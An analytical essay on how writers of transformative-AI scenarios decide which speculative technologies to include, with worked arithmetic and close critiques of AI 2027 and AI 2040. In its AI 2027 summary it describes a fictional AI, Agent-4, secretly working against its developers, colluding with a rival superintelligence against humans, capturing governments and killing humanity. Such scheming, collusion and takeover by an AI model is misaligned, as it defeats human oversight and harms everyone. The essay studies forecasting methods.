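# How forecasters choose which speculative technologies to include in scenarios of transformative AI

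## What a scenario writer has to decide

Scenarios of transformative AI describe how the world might change once AI systems can do much of the work that now requires human minds. Research groups, company executives, economists and independent forecasters write them for readers ranging from government planners to the general public. Many scenarios start with the AI systems of the day and follow their improvement over some years, until they do scientific research better than people. Because these systems can invent things that no human has managed to invent, the author has to decide which inventions to include, a problem that ordinary technology forecasting seldom raises.

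An author can have AI systems design machines that assemble goods molecule by molecule, copy human minds into computers or raise the intelligence of living people. An author can also include only improved versions of what exists, such as more robots, better drugs and cheaper chips, but this is also a claim about the future. Suppose a scenario reaches superintelligence in 2030 and shows people in 2040 falling ill, travelling and fighting wars much as they did in 2026. This implies that ten years of superhuman research produced nothing that changed those activities, or that something kept the results out of use. There may be good reasons for this, such as slow experiments, regulatory delays or people refusing the products, but the author should explain them, just as an author who includes molecular machines should justify that choice.

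The disputed items are speculative technologies, meaning technologies that nobody has built and whose feasibility, date or effect experts dispute.

### Transformative AI, superintelligence and scenarios

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who met this definition misunderstood it, so Karnofsky's longer version is worth having. Under it, AI is transformative if it fits any of these descriptions:

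- it can do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, and that technology then drives the transition;
- it can do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of all wages;
- it is itself the driving technology, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Whether a scenario has to say what AI invents depends on which description of transformative AI the writer uses. Under the first, a further invention is part of what makes the AI transformative, so a scenario that names none is incomplete. Under the second, AI can transform the world by doing existing jobs, so the writer needs no new physics, chemistry or biology.

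Superintelligence is a stronger notion than transformative AI. It means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Karnofsky took his definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and pointed out that AI could be transformative without being superintelligent, for instance by excelling in only a few important sciences.

A scenario is a specified course of future events. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), a review of 59 computing papers, adds that a scenario should trace back to current events, trends and policies. This is harder for speculative technologies, because nobody can describe some of the steps between today's laboratories and the finished product. The review also repeats futures researcher Cynthia Selin's warning that scenarios are "always selective and political", even when their writers aim for neutrality.

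### What the scenario is for

Whether a technology belongs in a scenario depends on the scenario's purpose. Barnett and colleagues use an established division of scenarios into predictive (what will happen), explorative (what can happen) and normative (how to reach a given target). For AI, it helps to separate explorative scenarios that show an outcome is possible from those that test a plan against it. This gives four purposes: prediction, recommendation, showing that something is possible, and testing plans.

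An author whose scenario is meant as a prediction should include a technology if it will probably exist, and matter, by the date in the story. How appealing, dangerous or widely discussed the technology is should not affect the decision.

A scenario that recommends a course of action may include a technology that would probably not arrive by default, because the author is urging people to build it. It may also leave out one that would arrive easily if the author wants people to avoid it. The author has to defend the claim that somebody could carry out the plan, and that the plan would not fail if the hoped-for invention came late.

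A writer who wants to prove that an outcome is possible, such as AI systems gaining control that humans cannot take back (a takeover scenario), needs only one route that works. A sceptic can reject the whole route by rejecting one disputed component, so the writer does well to use components that nobody disputes. If modest assumptions are enough to reach the conclusion (a sufficiency argument), stronger assumptions add nothing to the proof, but they may still matter for separate claims about how bad or how fast the outcome could be.

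The relevant standard for scenarios that test plans comes from defence planning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and then revised and checked by staff, recommends scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding of preparation. It compares these to a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, which governments plan for even when they think it unlikely. By that standard, a scenario can include an improbable technology because existing plans would fail against it. The plausibility requirement then has to exclude a great many candidates, since there are countless consequential inventions for which nobody has prepared.

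A document often serves more than one of these purposes, and disputes follow when a reader mistakes the author's advice for a forecast.

### The main candidates

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed technology in which machines would build products, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules precisely. Karnofsky listed a closely related idea, atomically precise manufacturing, among developments that could transform the world in their own right. Nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind, and there is an engineering dispute, discussed later with the takeover arguments, over whether one could work at all.

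Brain emulation, also called mind uploading, means running a detailed copy of a particular human brain on a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation by requiring an emulation to reproduce the internal causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary.

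Brain emulation research has advanced a good deal since 2008. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of adult fruit fly brains, and the estimated cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But Zanichelli and colleagues also report that no one has recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. A human brain has roughly a million times as many neurons as a fly's, according to the report's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025).

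Claims of success need care. In The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon Systems says it has connected an emulation of over 125,000 neurons to a virtual body. Its published code is based on a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, and the company had not yet released the new part, which links the model to the body. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) explains that the Shiu model gives every neuron the same electrical parameters and scales all the connections by one constant. A wiring map leaves out the exact strength and delay of each connection, among other things. Mineault writes that "we have not uploaded flies", referring to the popular fly demonstrations of September 2026.

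Brain-computer interfaces pass signals between a brain and a computer. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that in late 2026 the company Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had permitted a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. By then, more than 30 people had taken part in the company's work. The implant is still investigational and is meant to let people with paralysis control digital devices. The trial does not test whether such implants help healthy people think better, so a scenario that includes this use has to assume they do.

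That further step would be a form of human intelligence enhancement, which means raising human cognitive ability by technical means. Another route to it is reprogenetics: selecting or editing the genes of embryos or reproductive cells to influence children's traits. Authors often state the hoped-for gain in standard deviations (SD); one SD is 15 points on IQ scales. Clinics already screen embryos for inherited diseases, and some companies sell predictions for traits shaped by many genes, but nobody has demonstrated a large gain in intelligence this way. Even with better science, an embryo selected in 2027 would not become a twenty-year-old until about 2047.

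Self-replicating robots would mine, refine, manufacture and assemble everything needed for more robots. They are the least exotic candidate, since robots already work in factories, but no factory reproduces itself without human workers and a long chain of outside suppliers. The doubling time, which is how long the population of machines (or an economy) takes to double, matters most in a scenario. A population that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade, compared with fourfold if it doubles every five years.

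### Possibility, date, effect and belief

Arguments about these candidates tend to conflate the questions of whether the technology is physically possible, how soon it could come, whether it would change the outcome, and whether readers will believe it. The answers can differ widely, as they do for brain emulation.

Exploratory engineering uses known physics to work out which technologies are physically possible before anyone has the means to build them. Human brains exist, so matter can certainly do what brains do, but it is still unclear how much of the biology a copy of a brain must include. Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells, hormones and signalling peptides among the parts that might be necessary, and they hold that only experiments can settle the question.

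A scenario writer who includes brain emulation has to decide when it arrives. The Allen Institute's May 2026 article *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives three to eight years for full emulations of the fruit fly and zebrafish brains, and probably a few decades for the human brain. These figures describe neuroscience done by people with improving tools, so the writer can't simply copy them into a scenario that may include a superintelligence. Karnofsky thought that unexpectedly strong progress in AI could bring unexpectedly fast progress on almost any of the other transformative developments, perhaps on several at once.

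The most important decision is how much AI would speed up a technology's development. According to the summary of the emulation report, the main barrier to brain emulation is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. A superintelligence could design better microscopes and infer more from each recording, but a person or robot would still have to prepare and image the tissue. An author who moves human brain emulation from the 2050s to the 2030s is therefore assuming that the laboratory work speeds up too. Widespread use can also lag behind invention. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity, though they doubt that AI will take as long.

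A scenario writer also has to decide whether a technology would affect the transition, which is a separate question from whether it is possible or when it might arrive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo posted on LessWrong, considers emulation as a way to multiply trusted human thinking during a critical period, and treats its timing and usefulness separately. The order of events matters more here than the date. A writer who thinks emulations are possible can still leave them out of the scenario if they would arrive after superintelligent systems have settled who controls what.

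A scenario writer has to decide whether readers will find a technology believable, which is a separate question from whether it is possible. A writer may think molecular nanotechnology is likely but leave it out because readers would stop reading, and in that case we can't infer the writer's forecast from the omission. When people object that a technology "sounds like science fiction", they are saying that it is hard to believe, though they often present this as a reason to think it impossible. Sarma and colleagues argue that science fiction has shown predictive value for abrupt change, and cite cyberspace and ubiquitous social media as ideas that fiction explored first. These examples were chosen in hindsight, without counting the predictions that failed, so they support reading science fiction for ideas but are little evidence of how often its technologies arrive.

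### The arithmetic of details and routes

Each technology in a story is one more thing that has to come true. The conjunction rule of probability says that two claims together can never be more probable than either one alone. If a story contains five independent details and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a detailed story more probable than the same story with some details removed. A later section covers the experiments on this.

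Alternatives behave in the opposite way. Suppose there are five independent routes to the same result, each with only a 20% chance of working. The result fails to come about only if all five fail, so the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.67, or 67%.

A critic who knocks out one route has therefore done less damage than it seems: four remain, and the chance is still 59%.

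Both results assume independence, but the candidates above are probably not independent, because fast AI-driven laboratory work would help most of them. Suppose each of the five routes works only if such a speed-up occurs, the speed-up has a 25% chance, and each route then has an 80% chance of working. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls from 67% to about 25%, because all five fail without the speed-up. Shared causes can also make a detailed story more likely. If its five details all follow from a single event with an 80% chance, the chance that all five are true is 80% rather than 33%.

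Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five candidate technologies independently has a 20% chance of arriving within the period of the story. The most likely single story is then the one in which none arrives, with a probability of 33%, compared with about 8% for a story in which one named technology arrives and the other four do not. Even so, there is a 67% chance that at least one arrives and the most likely story is wrong. An author can reduce this risk by making no claim about a technology, so that the story is consistent with worlds that have it and worlds that don't. But it is hard to describe daily life, industry and war in 2040 without saying how people make things. The author can instead write that some major invention of this kind arrives, without naming it, and have a 67% chance of being right, though a planner cannot prepare in any detail for an unnamed invention.

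## AI 2027: ordinary robots in the story, exotic technology in the notes

In April 2025 a research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence. The group meant it as a prediction and stressed that it was not a recommendation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a shorter AI forecast in 2021, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the group's material to make it engaging. When the group published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, Rodriguez and Cox reported that millions of people had read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President Vance.

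The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. By March 2027 they write code better than the best human programmers. In September the company's safety team finds signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. In October a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story has an ending for each result. In the "race" ending the committee votes to keep using it, Agent-4 builds a superintelligent successor that serves Agent-4's interests, and AI systems wipe out humanity in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems whose reasoning its staff can read. Humans stay in control, though possibly only a small group of them.

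### Asking what would happen next

Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the present day and wrote the period up to mid-2025. They then asked "what would happen next" and wrote the following period, repeating this until they reached an ending. They threw the draft away and started again many times. During the process, they ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from over 100 people. They wrote the race ending first and say they weren't aiming for any particular outcome. They explain in a footnote that the slowdown ending was harder because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

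Under this procedure, a technology enters the story when it looks like the next thing to happen. There is no separate step for listing possible inventions and judging each one. This favours inventions that follow from events already in the story, such as robots from a converted car factory, over inventions that need a breakthrough at some unknown date. AI 2027 also describes its timeline as roughly the most likely one. As the earlier arithmetic showed, the most likely single story can leave out every speculative technology even when at least one will probably arrive.

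The difficulty grows as the AI systems in the story get smarter. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare forecasting events from October 2027 on to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They thought the project would lose much of its value if they ended the story by saying only that a superintelligence would find some way to win. So they gave the superintelligence actions they could describe, mostly office politics, lobbying and factory building, though a real one might act differently.

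### Which technologies appear, and where

Until 2029, the race ending relies mostly on robots. The United States and China set up special economic zones, where the government waives most regulation, and AI systems direct human workers there through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029, both countries have advanced missiles and drones, including insect-sized drones, and doctors can cure most diseases.

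The stranger technologies start to appear in 2030, after the AI systems have won. The AI systems kill the human population with biological weapons, and robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or possible revival. By 2035 the AI systems have turned trillions of tons of planetary material into rings of satellites around the sun. On Earth they keep bioengineered, human-like creatures that approve of everything the AI systems do. The main text therefore includes brain scanning, the first step of brain emulation, but no living person uses it and the plot doesn't depend on it.

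The slowdown ending has similar robots, and people receive more of the benefits. By May 2028 the robots match or exceed human dexterity in most kinds of movement. In 2029 people get fusion power, quantum computers, cures for many diseases and flying cars, and from about 2030 they begin to settle the solar system. The main text of this ending does not mention molecular nanotechnology or human intelligence enhancement.

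More technologies turn up outside the main text:

- A box that readers can expand describes engineered algae that cover the oceans and feed floating factories. Another box discusses superhuman persuasion and explains why the story does without it.
- Footnotes mention robots that mine the seabed, metal 3D printers far more precise than today's, lie detectors for humans, and human intelligence amplification. One footnote treats mind uploading as a legal question, asking whether people may make any number of copies of themselves.
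- Charts beside the text track the state of the world. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, reports in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that they show cures for cancer and ageing, and mind uploading, by 2029 even in the race ending. By 2030 they list nanobots (microscopic robots) and Dyson swarms (vast numbers of satellites collecting a star's energy) as emerging technologies.

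Someone who reads only the story would conclude that the authors expect robots and much better medicine by 2029. The charts, as Buterin describes them, also include an end to ageing, a far bolder forecast.

The box on persuasion gives the clearest explanation for leaving something out. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that claims of irresistible persuasion "naturally engender skepticism", and that they aren't sure even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into anything. They also point out that the plot would still work if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Of these reasons, only the doubt about whether such persuasion would work justifies leaving it out of a scenario meant as a prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story probably understates what superhuman persuasion could do.

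### A car factory that makes its own weight

The pace of the story depends on how fast a robot economy can grow. Kokotajlo and colleagues start from the Second World War, when governments had car factories switch to building planes and tanks. In the story, superintelligences manage a similar conversion about five times faster. By a rough calculation in the slowdown ending, converting a tenth of US car factories, which build about a million cars a month, might yield 100,000 robots a month. Those robots help build better factories, which make more and better robots.

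To judge how quickly this cycle could repeat, the authors ask how long a factory takes to produce its own weight. Kokotajlo and colleagues use the Tesla factory in Shanghai, which makes 750,000 vehicles a year. At about two tons each, that is 1.5 million tons. They have no figure for the weight of the factory, so they compare it with the Empire State Building, which has 2.77 million square feet of floor and weighs 365,000 tons:

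365,000 ÷ 2,770,000 ≈ 0.13 tons per square foot

The factory has 4.5 million square feet. At the same weight per square foot, it would weigh

4,500,000 × 0.13 ≈ 590,000 tons.

A factory of that weight makes its own weight in cars in a little under five months. AI 2027 uses a looser figure, "well less than a million tons", and concludes only that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in under a year. It also notes that the factory probably weighs less than this method suggests, because a skyscraper needs stronger supports than a factory.

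The arithmetic is correct, but a car factory doesn't make its own inputs. Steel, glass, batteries and chips come from other plants, which depend on mines, refineries and power stations. An economy that reproduces itself has to copy all of these. Suppose, for illustration, that the rest of this supply chain weighs nine times as much as the factory. The whole system would then weigh about 5.9 million tons, and at 1.5 million tons a year it would take about four years to produce its own weight. Weight is also a crude measure of difficulty, because a ton of chip-making equipment takes far more work to make than a ton of car body.

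Kokotajlo and colleagues partly account for this. They expect superintelligences to find new mines and better ways of processing ore, and in the early years the robot economy can buy what it lacks from the human economy. They assume a robot economy without such trade would double in about a year, over twice as long as the factory needs to make its own weight. This allows for suppliers that weigh about one and a half times as much as the factory. The box contains no estimate of the suppliers' actual weight, so a one-year doubling time is possible on this evidence but far from established.

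### Algae that double twice a day

Kokotajlo and colleagues think that even a year could be a large overestimate of the doubling time. Plant and insect populations often double in weeks, and bacteria do so in hours. Each organism has to carry everything it needs to reproduce, whereas a designer could split the work among specialised machines and ship parts between them. They then imagine the engineered algae, which only specially designed predator species can digest. The algae double twice a day, the predators turn them into useful products, and floating factories turn the products into rockets and more floating factories.

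According to a footnote, this would be about four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) faster than today's economy, which doubles about every twenty years. Twenty years contain about 7,300 days, or 14,600 half-days. Algae that double every half-day therefore double about 14,600 times as often as the economy, which is 4.2 orders of magnitude, so the claim is right. The other rates compare as follows, taking three weeks as an example for plants and insects:

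| What is growing | Doubling time | Speed relative to today's economy |
|---|---|---|
| Today's economy | 20 years | 1 |
| Robot economy without outside trade, in the story | about 1 year | 20 |
| Overall growth that the authors say they depict | 7 to 8 months | about 32 (1.5 orders of magnitude) |
| Fast-breeding plants and insects | 3 weeks | about 350 |
| Engineered algae | half a day | about 14,600 |

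AI 2027 also says that the algae would cover the entire ocean in two months. At the doubling rate it gives, this would take about 41 days, because a single cell a hundredth of a millimetre wide would need about 82 doublings to cover the oceans' area of about 360 million square kilometres.

But an economy could not keep growing at this rate. Two doublings a day is 730 a year, and the algae would run out of ocean long before then. Their growth would probably slow even earlier, because much of the open ocean is poor in nutrients and algae have to drift or be carried to reach new water. The comparison is also between a mass of algae and the output of a whole economy. The algae become useful only after the predator species and floating factories have processed them, and the box gives no growth rates for either.

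Living things show that matter can copy itself quickly, but not when people could build an engineered version. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit this, comparing themselves to inventors of the steam engine trying to guess how fast a modern car factory could produce its own weight and when anyone would build one. They call the algae possible "eventually" and leave them out of the timeline.

Yet the end of the race story seems to need faster growth than AI 2027 claims to depict. At the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month. If each robot weighs two tons, as much as a car, that is 24 million tons a year. If output doubled every seven or eight months, the zones would make roughly 16 billion tons of machines by the beginning of 2035, but the story has trillions of tons of satellites by then. To make two trillion tons, output would have to double about every four months. Even if the zones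 started with ten times as much output, counting factories and other goods, it would have to double about every five months. AI 2027 forecasts that growth will keep accelerating, so the faster rate doesn't contradict it, but the story doesn't show the machines that would make that rate possible.

### The charge of respectability

One critic argued in a forum post that the ending of AI 2027 was "optimized for respectability over accuracy". In the story, human-sized robots build factories that build more human-sized robots. The critic finds this fun to model but probably false, because anyone who wants to grow quickly has a strong reason to make the self-copying unit as small as possible. A small machine that got everything it needed from its surroundings would also need no supplies from the human economy, so its arrival would break suddenly with earlier growth.

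The argument doesn't require molecular nanotechnology. A sceptic who rules out both nanotechnology and engineered organisms will still accept that some smallest self-copying machine is possible, and the critic thinks a forecaster should then use that machine, which is unlikely to be a conventional factory. The critic also objects to ruling out nanotechnology and engineered organisms, because that means claiming that millions of superintelligences, thinking tens or hundreds of times faster than people, would make no headway in either field for years or decades.

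People usually defend that claim by saying that experiments take time. The critic replies that human-level robots, which the story already includes, could staff automated laboratories and run huge numbers of experiments at once. Smaller devices would also return results sooner, and the AI systems could stick to designs that their simulations predict well. But running thousands of experiments at once saves less time if researchers need each result before they can plan the next experiment. The critic accepts that a forecaster can assume many such delays, but doubts that doing so is cautious.

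Another reader pointed out that the box on algae already covers very fast self-replication. The critic conceded this but maintained that the main story has no race towards the smallest replicator. A different reader defended the concern for respectability, arguing that authors who lose everyone who thinks nanotechnology impossible will have little influence outside their own circle. That would be a good reason for a campaigner, but it fits poorly with AI 2027, which states that its goal is predictive accuracy and remarks in a footnote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tries to avoid "sci-fi baggage" in his own writing about AI.

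Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's five authors, also replied and sided with the critic. He wrote that the ending "undersells how crazy wildly superhuman AI will be". He had argued for a much stranger ending during the writing, and he still thinks it was a mistake not to make far more use of superpersuasion and nanotechnology. So the omission can't be treated as a forecast that all five authors shared. Larsen doesn't explain why he lost the argument. His colleagues may have thought these technologies were less likely, or only harder for readers to believe.

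AI 2027 mostly supports the critic for 2028 and 2029. Its robots are more varied than the objection suggests, since Kokotajlo and colleagues note that many are immobile machine tools and laboratory equipment, and some of the drones are tiny. But the growth still comes from factories. By early 2030, the robot economy has filled large parts of the ocean. Converted car factories could hardly do that in a little over a year, and the expansion looks more like the floating factories in the box. AI 2027 never describes the change from converted car factories to floating ones.

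However, whether to include such a replicator depends on how long superintelligences would need to design and build the first one, and neither the critic's argument nor the box includes an estimate. A replicator that doubled twice a day would overtake any economy of car-sized machines within weeks of the first working copy. It would dominate the rest of the story if that copy appeared in 2029, but by 2031 the humans in the race ending would already be dead, so it would change nothing for them.

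### Technology for the defenders

Buterin objects from the opposite direction, taking the technologies in the charts as given and asking who has them. He published his objection on his website on 10 July 2025, and Kokotajlo (2025) shared it on LessWrong the next day in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. As he reads the story, the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly where they were. He argues that a world that can cure ageing and upload minds must have extraordinary medicine and industry, and that people would use both to protect themselves.

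His main example is the biological attack at the end of the race story. He begins with defences that already exist or are under development, such as filtered air, ultraviolet lamps, rapid infection tests and treatments that strengthen the immune system. He guesses that better air would cut the spread of a disease by a factor of 4, fast testing by 3 and immune treatments by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18 if each works as well in combination as it does alone. He then adds what the technology of 2030 ought to allow, including tiny filters inside the nose and lungs, wearable devices that print and inject treatments, and robot bodies for uploaded people, with backups on Mars. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

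Buterin doesn't expect a clean victory for the humans, but he thinks a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI already in a powerful position from attacking. He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. An attacker with a superintelligent tool for finding software flaws will find many at first, but developers with comparable tools could find them before releasing their software. People facing a superhuman persuader could have their own AI adviser that is only slightly less capable.

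In any scenario, an author who introduces a technology should give it to everyone who could make, buy or copy it, or explain why they don't have it.

AI 2027 does explain some of the imbalance. In 2028 the governments waive regulation for robot factories, while new medicines still move slowly through the US Food and Drug Administration, so industry gets ahead of medicine. Control over the technology matters more. AI 2027 says December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. The American and Chinese superintelligences then secretly agree to support each other against the humans, and later design a joint successor with no rival. An AI in that position could withhold the defences Buterin describes, or supply ones that don't work.

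Buterin recognises that his defences work only if local authorities run physical security free of the leading AI's control, the AI cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and it has not persuaded people that defence is pointless. In the race ending, the AI has captured governments and media, so at least the first and third conditions fail. Better medicine would not be enough to save the characters. The main disagreement is over whether a single coalition of AI systems would gain that much control.

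AI 2027 doesn't explain what happens to OpenBrain's American rivals in the race ending, and this gap helps Buterin's argument. In July 2027 these companies release AI systems about six months behind OpenBrain's. In the slowdown ending, the government effectively shuts down the five leading rivals' projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The race ending has no such step, and the rivals drop out of the story. Their systems are obvious candidates for the second-strongest AI that Buterin wants on the defenders' side. They may fall too far behind to matter, since by September OpenBrain is making a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week.

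The story also omits people who have uploaded their minds. If uploading is available by 2029, as the charts show, some people should have copies of themselves, or robot bodies, by the time of the attack in mid-2030, and a disease can't infect a robot. Uploaded humans might still run on computers that the hostile AI controls, so they wouldn't necessarily change who wins, but the AI would have to deal with them separately. The much stranger ending that Larsen wanted would raise more such questions, because the authors would have to decide who owns each new invention, who can copy it and why the people under attack can't use it.

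## AI 2040: why human intelligence enhancement was left out

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*. Unlike the first, it recommends a course of action, called Plan A, which the group thinks is plausible enough to aim for. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the plan as a wish list. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo.

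In AI 2040, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments make a deal that delays it to 2040. AI companies have to publish their research, which makes it less profitable to race for better algorithms. Most progress comes from adding computing power, which governments can count and, if the deal fails, destroy. The governments hold AI at about the level of top human experts while researchers work on making superintelligence safe. The AI Futures Project has world output growing roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling about every 16 months.

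The scenario also briefly sketches other courses, including Plan S, in which governments freeze AI capabilities for much longer. One commenter on LessWrong said the aim was a freeze of more than 25 years. An author replied there that Plan S is a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A. According to the scenario, the main weakness of Plan S is that the deal will probably break down eventually.

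### Robots and lie detectors went in

AI 2040 does include technologies other than AI. When a reader complained that some technologies were missing, an author pointed to its treatment of robots, military power and lie detectors. Robots appear throughout the scenario because AI systems need them to build factories and power stations. Lie detectors become important in the part set in 2037.

Another reader asked why the lie detectors got so much space when nothing else seemed to depend on them. An author answered that they are an example of a social technology that AI could invent, and that a concrete story should show such changes. The author gave the detectors about a two-thirds chance of working if AI stays at the level of top human experts, and about 95% with superintelligence. The author also thought that whether Plan A is a good idea doesn't depend much on them.

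Lie detectors help hold the deal together. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a passage in which international agreements become more stable because cheating is so hard. In the LessWrong discussion, an author says that by 2040 governments are very confident that nobody is running a secret AI project, partly thanks to lie detectors, though they would probably have found a large project without them.

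AI 2040 includes lie detectors on the basis of a two-thirds chance that they will work and their large effects on society. If it applies the same standard to human intelligence enhancement, it must treat that technology as less likely to work or less important.

### Two questions from readers

One reader of the LessWrong post asked why so many forecasts ignore likely progress in other fields, and what brain-computer interface companies such as Neuralink and Merge Labs would be doing in the world of Plan A. The reader argued that if interfaces could raise people's intelligence by 3 or 4 standard deviations (45 to 60 IQ points), they would transform the world even if AI stopped improving. The reader also mentioned gene editing in adults and brain emulation, and thought there was a good chance that at least one of these technologies would work before superintelligence arrived.

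This objection is stronger against AI 2040 than it would be against AI 2027. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives so early that other fields have little time to make breakthroughs first. Plan A deliberately gives them ten more years, along with expert-level AI researchers and an enormous economy.

An author replied that they did not expect interfaces to add 3 or 4 SD, and that they otherwise "probably would have written a different scenario". The omission therefore rested on a forecast, which could change. In a later, less firm reply, a team member accepted the general point and admitted that the team had no doubt missed important things. They said they hadn't looked into interfaces much and that interfaces might deserve a bigger role earlier in the story.

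A second reader asked why Plan S left out human intelligence enhancement. The author who answered gave several reasons:

- The side scenarios got less detail than the main one, and Plan S trails off without reaching a definite outcome.
- Enhancement is less important than its supporters think, because a long halt could prepare the world for superintelligence in other ways.
- Enhancement might make things worse, for instance if smarter people raced to build superintelligence faster.
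- The topic "raise[s] a lot of hackles", so the author would bring it up only if it were important.

When the reader explained that they meant most of the population, the author added that this would take at least 40 years or so.

The plan's lack of detail is a weak reason for leaving out human intelligence enhancement. Even a short sketch should include what the plan depends on, so brevity excuses the omission only if enhancement is unimportant. The worry about controversy depends on the same judgement, since the author would have accepted controversy for something important enough. The case for leaving enhancement out therefore depends on whether it would work, come in time and help.

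### How large the gain could be

Methods that work on adults would be the most useful in a short scenario, but they have the weakest evidence. In the discussion, the pseudonymous writer kman, who had co-written a hopeful post about editing adults' genes, called that post "very overly optimistic". Editing adults' genes to raise intelligence would take breakthroughs both in editing and in delivering the edits to the brain. Another participant pointed out that growing up changes the brain in ways that are hard to undo. Many connections between neurons become fixed, and the brain prunes some of its long-range links. A gene that affects intelligence may have most of its effect in childhood, so changing it at 30 might achieve little.

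Brain interfaces avoid the genetic problem, but nobody knows which signals would make a healthy person think better. An advocate of reprogenetics in the discussion listed ideas such as linking several people's brains, adding long-range connections within one brain, or attaching lab-grown neural tissue, but considered them all speculative. Interfaces would also be hard to test. A researcher can measure reaction time in minutes, but a device that improves it may not improve philosophical or scientific insight.

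The same advocate was much more confident about reprogenetics, calling a gain of 2 SD "very likely" and 3 to 6 SD or more "pretty likely", in the first generation of children. To see what this would require, it helps to start with embryo selection, which companies already sell. A couple produces several embryos through IVF, and a laboratory gives each one a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. About half of the genetic variation in a population occurs between siblings, so the expected advantage of the highest-scoring embryo over the average one, in IQ points, is roughly

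gain = 15 × √(v ÷ 2) × k

Here v is the share of variation in IQ that the score explains, and k is how many standard deviations above the average the best embryo in the batch should be. The value of k is 1.16 for a batch of five and 1.54 for a batch of ten.

| Share of IQ variation explained | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.7 points |
| 10% | 3.9 points | 5.2 points |
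| 20% | 5.5 points | 7.3 points |
| 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

The published estimates differ mainly because they assume scores of different accuracy. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos could add 11.5 points once the science had matured, as in the bottom row. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used the scores available at the time and estimated a gain of about 2.5 points. It also found that the gain grows very slowly with the number of embryos and faster with the accuracy of the score. Individual results vary widely. In the large families it studied, the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest.

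Commercial services have not changed this much. *How to Make Superbabies*, a post by supporters of the technology, reports that the company Heliospect has offered to rank embryos by expected intelligence, among other traits. Even the post describes the advantage as slight. No child selected this way is close to adulthood, so estimates of the advantage come from testing the scores used for ranking on people already alive.

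Picking the best embryo from one batch can't produce the advocate's 2 SD, because even with a score as accurate as in the bottom row, a gain of 30 points would take a batch of nearly 20,000 embryos. Reprogenetics would need a stronger method, such as editing many variants at once or repeating the selection. In repeated selection, which clinics cannot do today, a laboratory would grow eggs and sperm from the cells of the best embryos, combine them and select again, passing through several generations before any child is born. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten might add as much as 65 points, but less if returns diminish.

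The advocate's main doubt is whether the variants' effects keep adding up. The scores come from people within the normal range, who each carry some helpful variants and lack others, and no known person carries nearly all of them. Beyond some point, further variants might add little because they all improve the same thing. The advocate thinks this is unlikely but accepts that it is hard to tell. A gain of 2 SD is therefore a reasonable possibility but much less certain than "very likely" suggests, and it depends on a method that nobody has yet.

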